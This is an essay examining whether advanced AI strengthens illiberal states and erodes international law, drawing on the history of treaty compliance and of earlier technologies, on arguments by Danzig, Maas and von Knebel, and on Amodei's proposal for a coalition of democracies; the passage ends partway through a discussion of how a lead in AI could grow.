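# Could AI Strengthen Illiberal States and Weaken International Law?

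## Why states follow international law, and how new technology has changed it

International law is the body of rules that states accept as binding in their dealings with one another. It governs matters ranging from air traffic to war, and has developed largely without a central authority to enforce it. Some scholars now argue that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will weaken it, because AI favours illiberal states over democracies and leaves the states that lead in AI with less need for common rules. Others expect the law to adapt, as it did to the aeroplane and the satellite. Much of this dispute concerns the older problem of why governments obey rules that nobody can force on them, and what happens to those rules when new technology changes what governments can do.

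International law comes mainly from treaties and custom. A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that join it. Custom arises when states follow a practice consistently and regard it as a legal duty, and it ordinarily binds even states that have signed no treaty on the matter. States often write custom into treaties. Denza's *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* traces the immunity of ambassadors from the practice of sixteenth-century rulers, through the writings of jurists such as Grotius, to the 1961 convention.

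A few rules support all the others: states may not conquer territory, they are equal in law whatever their size, they must keep their treaties, and they must settle their disputes peacefully. The 1969 treaty on the law of treaties, reproduced in Ecodalplus' *The Law on Treaties and Diplomatic Relations*, describes the duty to keep treaties as universally recognised. The ban on conquest is much more recent. In *A Moment of Peril—and Possibility—to Reimagine the International Legal Order*, Yale law professor Oona Hathaway told Gultasli that before the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928 war was lawful and the victor kept what it took. She calls the ban the bedrock of the present order, and adds that it suited the states that wrote it into the United Nations Charter in 1945, since they had largely finished acquiring territory. *The Laws That Rule Us* (Koskenniemi, 2025) discusses the historian Perry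 Anderson's charge that the phrase "sovereign equality" conceals Western, and above all American, dominance. By August 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American research institute, was discussing what to do if the prohibition on force collapsed.

### Why states comply

No world police force enforces international law. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if the states involved have consented to its jurisdiction, and any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto enforcement against itself. *The rational enforcement of international law* (Thompson, 2009) compares two broad ways scholars explain why states comply anyway. Officials may come to feel obligated to obey, or governments may calculate that obeying is in their interest. Thompson starts from a book by the legal scholar Andrew Guzman, who assumes that states are entirely selfish and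 still finds that they have reasons to comply.

One reason states follow international law is reciprocity, the fear that if a state stops cooperating, others will do the same to it. Diplomatic immunity is the standard example. Every state sends and receives diplomats, so a state's own envoys are, as Denza puts it, "in a sense hostages" for its good behaviour. Breaches as serious as Iran's acquiescence in the detention of American embassy staff, which began in 1979 and lasted more than a year, are rare. But reciprocity does little for human rights, because no government can credibly threaten to mistreat its own citizens in response to another government mistreating its citizens.

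States can punish violations of international law by retaliating. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Western states imposed economic sanctions and the Council of Europe expelled Russia, but the threat of such measures had failed to deter the invasion. Retaliation also burdens the state that carries it out, so each injured state would rather leave it to another.

Concern for reputation can lead states to comply with international law even when nobody punishes violations. In September 2020, a British minister told Parliament that a government bill would breach the country's withdrawal agreement with the European Union "in a very specific and limited way". Theresa May, a former prime minister, asked how future partners could then trust Britain's word. The government dropped the clauses in December after reaching a settlement with the EU, so reputation was at most one pressure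 among several. This fits Guzman's conclusion, as reported by Thompson, that reputation tips close decisions but seldom outweighs a vital security interest, and that a pariah state has little reputation left to lose. Von Stein points out in *The Engines of Compliance* that scholars also disagree about how far a state's bad reputation in one field carries over to another or outlasts a change of government.

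Some of the pressure to follow international law comes from inside the state. According to Denza, national courts have applied the diplomatic convention in hundreds of cases, including cases about whether a creditor may seize an embassy's bank account. Unlike international courts, national courts have bailiffs to enforce their rulings. But their judges have to be independent enough to rule against the government when the law requires it.

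Voters are a less certain check. Mallison and Mallison, in *The Naval Practices of Belligerents in World War II*, quote advisers to the American delegation at the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, who predicted that the public's sense of fair play would bring down any administration that approved unlimited submarine warfare. An American administration approved it in December 1941 and stayed in power.

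States also follow international law because powerful states back it. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, the United States led the coalition that drove its forces out, and Hathaway thinks other authoritarian rulers learned from this. A strong state may enforce a rule despite the burden if it gains enough from the order that the rule protects. Von Stein finds that rewards and penalties often work best when one powerful state applies most of them. This arrangement is weak when the enforcer itself breaks the rule. Hathaway told Gultasli that the American military operation in Venezuela, which she considers unlawful, drew only a modest response because other governments feared tariffs.

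These motives overlap, and together they produce a good deal of compliance without guaranteeing it. Researchers have not settled how much states comply. *Compliance with International Law in a Dynamic Equilibrium* cites work by Luckner and Fikfak, who found that states as a network often tend towards non-compliance, and that compliance rates settle early and then change little. If that holds widely, a rule's first years matter a great deal, as does the behaviour of whichever states are strongest at the time.

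### Democracies, autocracies and illiberal states

The argument about AI also depends on sorting states by how they govern themselves. The most widely used measurements come from the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, which draws on more than 4,200 scholars and country experts. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses V-Dem's data to place every country in one of four classes. The figures below are for the end of 2025.

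| Class | What defines it | Countries | Share of world population | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracy | Free and fair elections, plus courts and a legislature that restrain the executive, civil liberties and equality before the law | 31 | 7% | Denmark, Germany, Japan, Taiwan |
| Electoral democracy | Free and fair multiparty elections, with adequate freedom of speech and association | 56 | 19% | United States, Canada, United Kingdom, Brazil |
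| Electoral autocracy | Multiparty elections that fall short of free and fair, or too little freedom around them | 57 | 46% | India, Russia, Türkiye, Singapore |
| Closed autocracy | No multiparty elections for the executive | 35 | 28% | China, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates, Vietnam |

Autocracies outnumber democracies by 92 to 87, and about three-quarters of the world's people live in them. China is a closed autocracy. The United States lost its status as a liberal democracy in 2025, for the first time in more than fifty years, because power rapidly became concentrated in the presidency. The index of legislative constraints on the executive fell by a third in one year, while the scores for elections stayed stable. Nord and colleagues mark this classification as uncertain because the country's scores are close enough to the boundary that it could still be a liberal democracy.

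An autocracy, or authoritarian state, is one whose voters cannot in practice remove their rulers, and V-Dem's lower two classes match this definition fairly well. "Illiberal state" is a wider and looser term, and V-Dem has no class of that name. It means a state whose rulers face weak limits from courts, elections, the press or an opposition, though the state may still hold elections that the government could lose. All autocracies and some electoral democracies are illiberal in this sense, but it would be odd to apply the term to Canada or Portugal, which V-Dem puts in the same class as the United States.

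A simple division of the world into democracies and autocracies is even cruder. Twenty-one countries are so close to the line that measurement error could put them on either side, so there might be anywhere from 74 to 95 democracies. The division also hides change, since 44 countries, including Italy and the United Kingdom, were becoming less democratic in 2025. A bigger problem for theories of international law is that regime type is a poor guide to which states break the rules. Russia invaded Ukraine, and both are electoral autocracies in these data.

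### What earlier technologies did to the rules

Lawyers have long noticed that inventions disrupt treaties. Picker's *A View from 40,000 Feet* (2007) describes technology's role in the "creation, alteration and destruction" of international law, and Matthijs Maas's *International Law Does Not Compute* makes a similar threefold division for AI. But technology is rarely the only cause of change. Burchardt's *Does Digitalization Change International Law Structurally?* (2023) cautions that digital tools may only speed up a shift that political forces had already begun, a caution that also applies to older technologies.

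Submarines are the clearest example of a technology that led states to abandon a rule. Under the traditional law of naval warfare, a warship that met a merchant vessel had to stop and search it, and could sink it only after bringing the people aboard to safety. A large cruiser could do this, but a submarine had no room for another ship's crew and, once surfaced, could be sunk by a single deck gun. Germany abandoned the procedure in the First World War, but Britain and the United States insisted afterwards that submarines must follow it. A draft treaty of 1922 failed when France declined to ratify it. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 restated the rule, and a 1936 protocol extended it indefinitely. The protocol added that lifeboats counted as a place of safety only if land or another vessel was near enough to make them safe.

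The German navy copied the protocol into the code it issued to submarine commanders. By 17 October 1939, less than seven weeks into the war, Germany had ordered attacks without warning on all enemy merchant ships. Britain had meanwhile told merchant captains that they could fire first if the enemy adopted such a policy. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan straight after the attack on Pearl Harbor. The Allied tribunal at Nuremberg found that Admiral Dönitz, who had commanded the German submarines, had violated the protocol. But it declined to base his sentence on those breaches, citing British orders and American practice in the Pacific, according to the judgment reproduced on the history website PHDN.

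Mallison and Mallison read the episode differently. Merchant ships carried guns, sailed in convoys and reported submarines, so in their view the ships had effectively become warships and were lawful targets. This is a serious point, and it means that the organisation of total war damaged the rule as much as the submarine did. Even so, the text that states agreed in 1936, after the experience of 1914–18, did not govern what their navies did. It required every navy to give up the submarine's main advantage when the navy needed it most. A milder version of the problem may be returning. Fiveson (2020), in *Disruptive Technology and the Future of International Law*, observes that warships without crews may be unable to perform the old duty of rescuing people in distress at sea, and that the richest navies could, by building such ships, escape an obligation that poorer ones still carry.

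Offshore drilling, by contrast, created new law. In the early twentieth century a coastal state's rights generally ended at the edge of its territorial sea, often only three nautical miles out. By the 1940s oil companies could foresee drilling well beyond that. In September 1945 President Truman claimed US jurisdiction over the resources of the country's continental shelf, the shallow submerged margin of the continent, while leaving the waters above open to all. The United States acted alone and no treaty authorised the claim, but other coastal states mostly copied it because they had shelves of their own, and in 1958 a convention made it general law. The convention extended a state's rights to a depth of 200 metres, or further wherever exploitation was possible, so the legal boundary moved outward as drilling technology improved. In 1982 states replaced this open-ended test with one based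 mainly on distance from the coast.

Satellites put an upper limit on states' sovereignty over the skies above them. The Chicago Convention of 1944 recognises each state's complete sovereignty over the air above its territory, and in May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane that had violated its airspace. But when Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, passed over much of the world in 1957 without permission from the countries below, no government protested. Soviet diplomats later argued that spying from orbit was unlawful, but they dropped the argument in 1963, when their own country had reconnaissance satellites in service. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 then declared space free for all states to explore and use. States kept sovereignty over their airspace, but its upper limit has never been precisely defined.

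The treaties' limits on military activity are also neither entirely clear nor comprehensive, according to Freeland, a scholar of space law. Automation has since strained the treaty's requirement to consult before any activity that might harmfully interfere with another operator. That requirement assumes there is time to talk, but automated systems now change a satellite's orbit in a split second to avoid a collision, according to War on the Rocks, a journal of security affairs.

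For the continental shelf and satellites, the states best placed to use the technology wanted a common rule, and most others either gained from it or could not prevent it. The submarine rules had no such support once war began. Does advanced AI strengthen illiberal states against democracies, and does it make the states and companies that lead in AI more willing to act outside common rules? If so, will international law gain new support, as it did for the seabed and space, or lose the support it depends on, as the submarine rules did?

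## The case that AI strengthens illiberal states and so weakens international law

No single author makes the whole argument. Security writers have argued that new technology favors authoritarian states. Political scientists have argued that automation removes the reasons rulers had for sharing power, and international lawyers have argued that AI gives strong states less reason to keep their treaties. Together, these claims connect a government's control over its own citizens to the rules between states, though some of the links between them are weaker than the claims themselves.

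### Technology and the liberal order

Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the US Navy, made an early version of this case in *An Irresistible Force Meets a Moveable Object* (2017). He listed AI among several technologies, including robotics, biology and quantum computing, that were advancing together and might do to the liberal order what the printing press and the telescope did to the Church. He used "liberal order" to mean both American democracy and the world order that the United States had tried to build since 1945.

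Danzig began with liberal politics' assumption that each person is the best judge of his or her own interests. Software, he argued, was beginning to predict people's choices better than those around them could. He cited a study in which an algorithm predicted a person's preferences better than an average colleague when given ten of the person's Facebook "likes", better than a family member when given 150, and better than a spouse when given 300. As such predictions improve, people hand over more decisions. He thought China was moving tentatively towards a state that uses technology both to serve and to control its population, and that it was unclear whether that model or the American one would spread, even within the United States. He noted that in 2017 China had only local and sectoral trials of a "social credit" rating for its citizens, and that American credit scores and security vetting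 were similar efforts.

A liberal state's scruples could then put it at a disadvantage abroad. Danzig asked what happens if a rival leaves major decisions in war to machines while a democracy keeps a slower, more error-prone human in charge, or if a rival enhances its soldiers with drugs. The democracy must either accept the disadvantage or copy the practice and give up part of what made it liberal. Technology was also giving terrorist groups and large corporations power closer to that of states. Danzig expected authoritarian governments to cope better with this because respect for individual liberties does not hold them back and they commonly treat companies as an arm of the state. A senior figure at one of the largest American corporations told him that the firm wanted to be like Switzerland, neutral and engaged with everyone.

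Danzig also saw the American lead shrinking. The United States accounted for more than half of the world's output at the end of the Second World War and about a quarter by 2017. The government had once dominated the market for advanced technology, but civilian research and development in the country was now two and a half times the government's. Commercial technology spreads quickly, so a state in second place can soon catch up, and Danzig concluded that the technologies of the day "tend to be equalizers". He also feared that accidents, or rival countries' machine systems reacting to one another in ways no government intended, would frighten citizens into demanding more authoritarian rule.

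Danzig presented this as one of many possible futures and acknowledged that he might be wrong in every respect. He was also writing about the liberal order, which is different from the international legal order. The Soviet Union helped draft the UN Charter and joined the Outer Space Treaty, and the Charter's protection of sovereignty suits autocrats well. A world in which authoritarian states held more power could therefore be less liberal but still lawful.

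### How AI could wear treaties away

In *International Law Does Not Compute*, Matthijs Maas, a scholar at the Institute for Law & AI, distinguishes three effects of AI on international law: development, displacement and destruction. In development, states adapt old rules or write new ones to cover what AI makes possible. In displacement, software takes over legal functions such as monitoring compliance or arbitrating disputes. In destruction, a body of rules gradually loses its influence over what states do.

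Writing in 2019 about the decade ahead, Maas thought that states could in principle meet many of AI's challenges by patching, and that AI might even help to enforce compliance. A largely automated international law looked unlikely to him. He still concluded that AI would in practice be destructive to key areas of the law. The gaps it opens will be hard to patch, and the strategic capabilities it offers weaken the reasons powerful states have for taking full part in treaty regimes or complying with them. (A regime, in this sense, is the set of rules and institutions that covers one subject, such as arms control.)

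A new capability can weaken an arms control treaty without any state formally breaking it. The Outer Space Treaty bans stationing nuclear weapons in orbit, but Soviet engineers evaded the ban by designing a missile whose warhead would come down before completing an orbit. In the mid-2010s the United States fitted new fuzes to existing submarine-launched warheads, making them far more effective against missile silos. This did not breach New START, the treaty with Russia that capped the two countries' arsenals, because the treaty counted warheads and launchers and the United States had added none. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advanced AI Governance*, Maas's 2023 survey of the field, lists both cases, along with technologies that strengthened the law, such as the satellites that check whether states are complying with treaties.

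*AI, Governance Displacement, and the (De)Fragmentation of International Law* (Maas, 2021) sets out ten roles that AI could play in the legal order. Some are helpful, such as revealing conflicts between separate bodies of rules or helping to resolve them. Three others, which Maas calls differential enabler, driver of value shifts and asymmetric weapon, could contribute to the contestation or erosion of the order.

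"Differential enabler" suggests a technology that helps some states more than others. A treaty reflects the relative strength of the governments that negotiated it, so a state that gains a lot from AI may now be able to get better terms or do without the treaty.

A driver of value shifts changes what governments or publics want, so a rule loses support even though it is no harder to obey. Danzig's example of decisions in war fits here, because a public used to machines choosing targets may stop insisting that a human choose them. Older technologies seem to have had similar effects on whole societies. The Institute for Law & AI's survey lists bronze working, chariots and cavalry among those that pushed states towards inequality and autocracy, and ironworking and the industrial revolution among those that pushed the other way.

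An asymmetric weapon is one that some states can use against the legal order while others cannot or will not. Maas's 2025 book, *Architectures of Global AI Governance*, uses the related term "anti-law weapon." According to *A Review of Matthijs M. Maas' Book* (Rayón-Viña, 2026), Maas applies the term to AI when its users manipulate public opinion, undermine trust in elections or systematically exploit the weaknesses of multilateral institutions. This is where his framework comes closest to a claim about illiberal states, because a government that does not depend on free elections has less to fear from tools that disrupt them.

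Maas sees some risk that distinct regimes will become obsolete, which is narrower than the word "destruction" suggests and far short of the collapse of the ban on conquest. He also doesn't treat the outcome as settled. In his doctoral dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence Governance under Change*, he expected states to use AI both to support treaties and to contest them, and his 2025 book, as the Institute for Law & AI describes it, presents the governance of AI as a matter of human choice. The literature behind the erosion claim was also thin. In the institute's 2023 survey, the entry on the erosion of international law cites only Maas's own 2019 article. Rayón-Viña finds that the book treats the conflict over power, meaning who gains and who loses from each reform, only tangentially, so that part of the argument has to draw on other writers.

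### The argument in five links

Put in its strongest form, the argument consists of five claims:

1. AI makes illiberal rule more secure at home.
2. AI adds to the power of illiberal states abroad, relative to democracies.
3. AI makes leading developers, both the states that lead in AI and the companies that build it, more willing to act alone or outside common rules.
4. AI lets strong states manage without the cooperation of others.
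5. The international legal order depends on what is thereby lost: the restraint of strong states and their need for one another.

The list describes two ways international law might weaken, rather than a single chain of events. First, illiberal governments that are secure at home and powerful abroad might weaken the law because they care less about it. Second, states that no longer need partners might weaken it whatever their form of government, so this danger would remain even if every country leading in AI were a liberal democracy.

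The argument that AI weakens international law by strengthening illiberal states also relies on a premise missing from the list, that these states break international law more readily than democracies do. The record only partly supports this, since the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare in 1941 and carried out the operation in Venezuela that Hathaway considers unlawful. A defender could reply that the United States had become less liberal by the time it acted in Venezuela, but the 1941 order is harder to explain that way.

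### Why rulers shared power, and why they might stop

The fullest case that AI favours illiberal rule starts from the history of democracy. In *Tearing at the Seams*, Moritz von Knebel (2026) reviews work in political science, economics and security studies to explain why rulers agreed to share power. He focuses on transitions that rulers led or accepted rather than on revolutions. He argues that rulers shared power because doing so served their own interests, under conditions that AI may now remove.

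One such condition was the mass army. Rulers could more easily recruit large numbers of citizens to risk their lives if they offered political rights in return. The vote was a more credible reward than a promise of future benefits, because citizens could use it to hold the government to its word. Most of Europe's universal suffrage laws date from around major wars. Rulers also raised taxes to pay for wars, and citizens who faced higher taxes demanded a say.

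Industry made rulers and owners depend on the population in another way. By the late nineteenth century, factory owners in Britain and the United States needed educated workers, which made public schooling worth paying for and gave workers bargaining power. Von Knebel admits a difficulty with this argument, which is that the benefits of schooling took decades to arrive and were widely spread, so an individual factory owner had little reason to support it.

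Where growth narrowed the gap between rich and poor, the rich also had less to fear from voters who might tax them. They had even less to fear if they could move their wealth abroad when taxes rose too high. Oil reserves can't be moved, which von Knebel offers as one explanation of why the Gulf monarchies grew rich without becoming democratic.

Once established, democracies also competed well with other systems. Von Knebel cites a finding by the economist Daron Acemoglu and colleagues that income per head rises by about 20 per cent after a country democratises. Democracies have a good record in war and seem to have handled information better than autocracies. In the Soviet Union, where a small centre made the decisions, planners could not process enough information to allocate resources well or correct their mistakes.

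Automation affects each of these. Drones and autonomous weapons reduce the need for soldiers, and so the need to offer them anything. AI reduces the need for educated workers, and although building it still takes scarce talent, it does not take a whole educated population. If most of the gains go to those who own data and compute (the specialised chips and data centres on which AI runs), inequality rises and the rich have more to lose from redistribution. They then resist it harder, which raises inequality again. Autocrats also benefit because surveillance makes revolt easier to prevent, automated forces may make coups less likely, and AI could let a central government process the volumes of information that Soviet planners could not. A government with no concern for privacy can pool all its data in one place, which suits machine learning. Citizens of such a state would become irrelevant,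 which von Knebel, following the historian Yuval Noah Harari, considers harder to fight than exploitation. A strike achieves little against an employer who does not need the workers.

Von Knebel ranks the automation of labour and a possible rise in inequality as the greatest threats to democracy, with automated armies and cheaper repression contributing. He also judges that better information processing is the advantage democracies are most likely to lose, though he does not rank that loss as the greatest threat.

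He acknowledges that the evidence is mixed. One popular theory is that citizens with guns forced rulers to grant rights, but there is little correlation between armed populations and democracy, and he gives the theory little weight. One study of 132 countries over 37 years found that autocracies were less innovative, but other studies found no such link. Democracies may win wars mainly because they choose them more carefully, or because of traits that also made them democratic. The evidence on how AI affects inequality is inconclusive, and some research he cites finds that it narrows gaps within occupations. Modern democracy is also so recent that researchers have few cases to compare.

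Another objection is that a right can outlast the reason it was granted. Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960 and the United States ended its draft in 1973, and neither government took the vote away from the people it no longer needed as soldiers. But both governments still needed those people as workers and taxpayers. Von Knebel thinks taxpayers might keep some check on wars even after armies are automated. That check would also weaken if machines came to produce most of the income that governments tax. So the theory is most persuasive where automation removes several kinds of dependence on citizens at once, and much less persuasive where it affects only the army. The theory is also mainly about democracies decaying, so it implies that there will be more illiberal states but explains less about how much stronger the existing ones will become.

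### Bremmer's J-curve

In *The J Curve* (2006), the political scientist Ian Bremmer plotted countries' stability against their openness. Openness is the movement of people, goods and ideas across a country's borders and within them. Stability is the ability to withstand shocks and to avoid causing them. Closed states such as North Korea are fairly stable. A country that begins to open becomes less stable, because the old controls fail before new institutions can replace them. If it gets through this period, it ends up more stable than any closed state, which gives the curve its J shape.

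Bremmer has since argued that closed systems may become more stable than open ones. The left arm of the curve would then rise above the right. Autocrats always had a reason to avoid the dip, but reformers could argue that the country would be more stable once it had passed through. If the curve has flipped, they can no longer argue this, and closing the country may be the quickest way for the elected leader of a troubled democracy to stabilize it. This goes further than von Knebel's argument that rulers may lose their reasons to include citizens, because a flipped curve would give rulers a reason to exclude them.

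A curve like this illustrates a relationship but does not measure it. Finding out whether AI has raised the left arm requires studies of surveillance, protest and repression. A state can also be stable without being powerful. North Korea has outlasted many predictions of its fall without becoming rich or gaining much influence over the rules other states live by.

### From security at home to power abroad

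Illiberal states must therefore also gain strength relative to democracies, and von Knebel gives some reasons to expect this. Democratic armies have benefited from loyal soldiers and from better technology, which came partly from competitive civilian markets. Automated weapons make soldiers' loyalty less important, and if AI does most of the inventing, he sees no obvious reason why democracies should remain better at it. He also expects autocracies to be more willing to use controversial weapons. Danzig's point about equalisers supports the same conclusion, because the leading state loses most when technology levels out, and the United States has led since 1945.

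But levelling helps whichever states are behind, whatever their form of government. Rayón-Viña reports that Maas's book describes the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, France, South Korea and Singapore as challengers to the United States and China. Three of these are autocracies and two are democracies. Von Knebel notes that autocracies used to be good at pouring resources into weapons manufacture, an ability that could matter less once everyone can obtain production resources more easily. It is also not obvious that automation would correct a ruler who picks the wrong war. One explanation of democracies' military record is that opponents of war can speak up and voters can punish failure, and better weapons would not give autocracies either of these checks.

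The arguments that AI shifts power towards illiberal states are thus about types of government. They would need support from a comparison of actual states' chips, money, talent and armies.

### Managing without other states

The next two claims concern what leading states want and what they need. The closest Danzig comes to a mechanism for the first is the pressure to copy a less scrupulous rival, and Maas adds the appeal of strategic advantage. In *Digital Disintegration*, Stephen Weymouth instead argues that states are vulnerable because a handful of private companies control the critical inputs to AI, beyond the reach of domestic regulation and multilateral oversight. Governments respond by seeking authority over their own digital infrastructure, often through selective alliances with firms and other governments. The resulting coalitions, which Weymouth calls techno-blocs, coordinate control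 over key inputs and exclude outsiders. In his account, they replace multilateral cooperation with strategic and often illiberal alignment.

Techno-blocs would weaken common rules, but they do not show that AI makes states feel strong enough to act alone. States join them because they depend on something they do not control. A government acting out of vulnerability, unlike one acting out of strength, might prefer a reliable treaty if it could get one. Powerful states also acted alone long before AI, so examples of unilateral conduct prove little without evidence that AI changed what these governments wanted. Danzig and Maas mostly assume that it did.

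Reciprocity, retaliation and reputation give states reasons to comply with international law because each state needs something that others can withhold. AI might reduce that need for strong states. A government with excellent surveillance of its rivals could rely less on treaty inspectors. One with automated forces could fight with fewer allies and have fewer casualties to explain to its public. If machines also did much of the work in its factories and laboratories, it would have less to fear from sanctions. A state with all three advantages could care little about a reputation for breaking its word. This is the most alarming version of the argument, and it is largely conjecture. Maas asserts that AI weakens the rationale for compliance, but no one has shown that any state is self-sufficient in this way or close to it.

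There are reasons to doubt this argument. The supply chain for advanced chips includes lithography machines from the Netherlands and factories in Taiwan, so even the leaders in AI depend on other countries. No state, however strong, can remove on its own the risk Danzig saw of rival machine systems setting each other off. States would also keep their old reason to follow some rules, such as diplomatic immunity, because even the country with the best AI will still have ambassadors abroad.

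Combining the claims raises a more awkward problem. If technology tends to equalise states, as Danzig believed, then no state should be able to do without the others. Strong states can manage alone only if AI concentrates power, but illiberal states can gain on the United States only if power spreads to at least some of them. Both can happen if a very small group that includes China takes the lead while everyone else falls behind, but the general argument does not establish such a specific forecast. *AI World Order* (2025) presents AI as both centralising and decentralising power, because it strengthens authoritarian surveillance and large technology companies while also giving new tools to non-state actors. On that view, international law becomes less coherent even though no state becomes self-sufficient, so the fourth claim would be unnecessary.

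### What the legal order depends on

International lawyers have argued for the last claim on grounds that don't involve AI. In *The End of the U.S.-Backed International Order*, Hakimi and Cogan (2025) argue that international law depended on American power for decades. As the U.S.-led order changes, they expect the content and structure of the legal system to change too.

This supports the idea that international law needs powerful backers, but it describes dependence on one state, the United States. AI could then weaken the law by strengthening rivals that want different rules, or by leaving the United States with less interest in the rules it used to uphold. It could also strengthen the law if an American lead in AI came with a renewed willingness to back it. The outcome depends on which state leads and how leading affects its government's aims. Hakimi and Cogan also write of change, and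 a legal system can change a great deal without disappearing.

Maas thinks AI may erode some treaties, but the rules on which all the others rest could survive that. The submarine rules failed in 1939, yet six years later states wrote the ban on conquest into the UN Charter. The loss of particular treaties would endanger the whole order only if the damage spread, for example by persuading governments that no agreement is worth much once technology has moved on. The disagreement that von Stein describes, over how far reputations carry from one field to another, applies here. A government that uses AI to escape an arms treaty may go on respecting its neighbours' borders and airspace, or it may conclude that those rules are optional as well.

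## What a democratic lead in AI would do: two opposed views

AI's effect on international law may depend on which state leads in AI and how leading changes that state's aims. Some people who build AI want democracies to lead and to use that lead to protect a liberal order. Their critics reply that a large lead would tempt any government to place itself above common rules and would frighten its rivals into breaking them. Both sides expect AI to greatly affect state power, but they disagree about whether democratic institutions at home would still restrain a government's conduct abroad once few states could match its power.

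### Amodei's coalition of democracies

The most detailed plan for a democratic lead comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that develops Claude. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he wrote that he saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy or peace as he expected it to favour health. He thought AI could help either side in a conflict and would probably improve the propaganda and surveillance on which autocrats rely, so democracies would have to fight for a good outcome.

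Amodei proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for AI, expand its own systems quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority (the stick) and offer a share in AI's benefits (the carrot) to more and more countries in exchange for their support for its strategy of promoting democracy. The most hostile governments would become isolated, until they too were better off giving up the competition and accepting the offer. Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the advantage democracies held when the Soviet Union collapsed.

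Amodei compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the programme that President Eisenhower announced in 1953 to share civilian nuclear technology. The programme helped create an international inspection agency, but India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a Canadian-supplied reactor that used American heavy water. A coalition could withdraw AI more easily than a reactor if it rented out access to its models and kept the trained parameters to itself.

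Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposes that members share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another and deny them to adversaries. They would agree on compatible safety standards, track terrorists who might use AI to make biological weapons, and defend one another with AI. They would also spread the economic gains, for example by harmonising their approval of new medicines, and coordinate their response to unemployment. Every member would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it.

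The coalition would begin with like-minded democracies and then admit other countries willing to meet its standards. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs. Amodei would like the whole world to join eventually. If it does not, he expects the coalition to be well placed to contain and outcompete the regimes that remain committed to repression. This offer is softer than the 2024 one, because a government could apparently join by accepting limits on how it uses AI, without supporting a campaign to spread democracy.

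Amodei wants democracies to lead in AI, not just keep level with autocracies. In his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argues that each generation of AI can help design the next, so whoever is ahead may pull further away. He also argues that even a stable balance would leave each autocracy free to repress its own people with little risk of revolt. He later compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

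In *2028* (2026), Anthropic said it wanted a democratic lead of 12 to 24 months. It argued that in a neck-and-neck race, companies would feel pressure to release models without proper testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It also expected talks with China on AI safety to go best when the United States was far ahead.

Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies, so it stands to gain from controls that deny them chips. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that Amodei's proposals cannot be separated entirely from his company's commercial interests. This commercial interest is a reason to examine Amodei's argument closely, but does not refute it. He also calls for compulsory testing of advanced models, including Anthropic's, and for the government to have the power to block their release.

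### The limits he sets on democracies

Amodei thinks democracies could also misuse AI to seize power. He compares armed democracies to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it. In his January essay, he ranks the actors most likely to misuse AI in this way. The Chinese Communist Party comes first, because it combines advanced AI with autocracy and a high-tech surveillance state. Democracies that are competitive in AI come second, ahead of other undemocratic countries with large data centres and of AI companies.

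His general rule is that democracies should use AI for national defence except in ways that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. He would allow fully autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy, under close scrutiny, because democracies may need both to defend themselves. His main fear about the weapons is that a handful of people could command an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. Soldiers can refuse an unlawful order, and replacing them with drones would remove that check.

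The June essay turns some of this into proposals for American law. Courts and legislators, as well as commanders, would oversee autonomous weapons, possibly through an "off switch" controlled by judges or a legal review panel. The government could not use these weapons against people in the United States. Congress would stop agencies from buying personal data in bulk from private companies, and anyone facing government action would have access to AI at least as capable as the government's. Amodei also wants AI companies to divide power internally more than ordinary firms do.

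Most of these limits protect a democracy's citizens from their own government. They do much less for other states, which international law protects. The ban on autonomous weapons would apply only at home, so the armed forces could still use them against foreign adversaries. Amodei also supports helping democratic intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", which could conflict with the rule against intervening in another state's internal affairs. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had broken that rule by supporting rebels in Nicaragua.

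He does propose one international limit. Democracies would first firmly prohibit their own abuses of AI, then use that example to build an international taboo. Some large-scale uses of AI for surveillance and propaganda, and some offensive uses of autonomous weapons, would count as crimes against humanity. But neither the United States nor China has joined the International Criminal Court, which tries such crimes. A taboo can influence governments without a court to enforce it, though it would have more influence if the coalition's strongest member let outsiders judge its conduct.

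The plan also depends on the leading democracy staying democratic. V-Dem stopped classing the United States as a liberal democracy as Congress came to restrain the president less, and Amodei's safeguards rely heavily on Congress. A writer in Current Affairs, an American political magazine, objects that Amodei divides the world into good democracies and bad autocracies while helping to arm a government that had just invaded a sovereign country. Amodei acknowledges that safeguards are eroding in some democracies. He proposes strengthening them because he sees no other way to counter autocracies that have powerful AI.

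### Why a leader might want fewer common rules

The opposing view is that a state with a large lead has less reason to limit itself in exchange for other states' restraint. Two equally strong rivals can each give up a weapon and both become safer. If one of them pulls far ahead, it gives up more by disarming and gains less, because the other side's weapon hardly threatens it. The leader may still obey rules that suit it.

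A state that expects its lead to grow has a reason to put off negotiating, because it can hope for better terms later. The state that is falling behind wants an agreement now but would lose interest if it began to catch up, so the two may never be ready to sign at the same time.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse, includes a simple model of how a small lead could grow. In the model, the size of an economy at time *t* is *e* raised to the power *t*ⁿ, with *n* greater than 1, so growth keeps accelerating. A second economy follows the same path but is ahead by a fixed time *c*. This leader is larger by a factor of *e* raised to the power (*t* + *c*)ⁿ − *t*ⁿ, which increases with time. If *n* is 2 and *c* is 1, the leader is about 20 times larger at *t* = 1 and about 150 times larger at *t* = 2.

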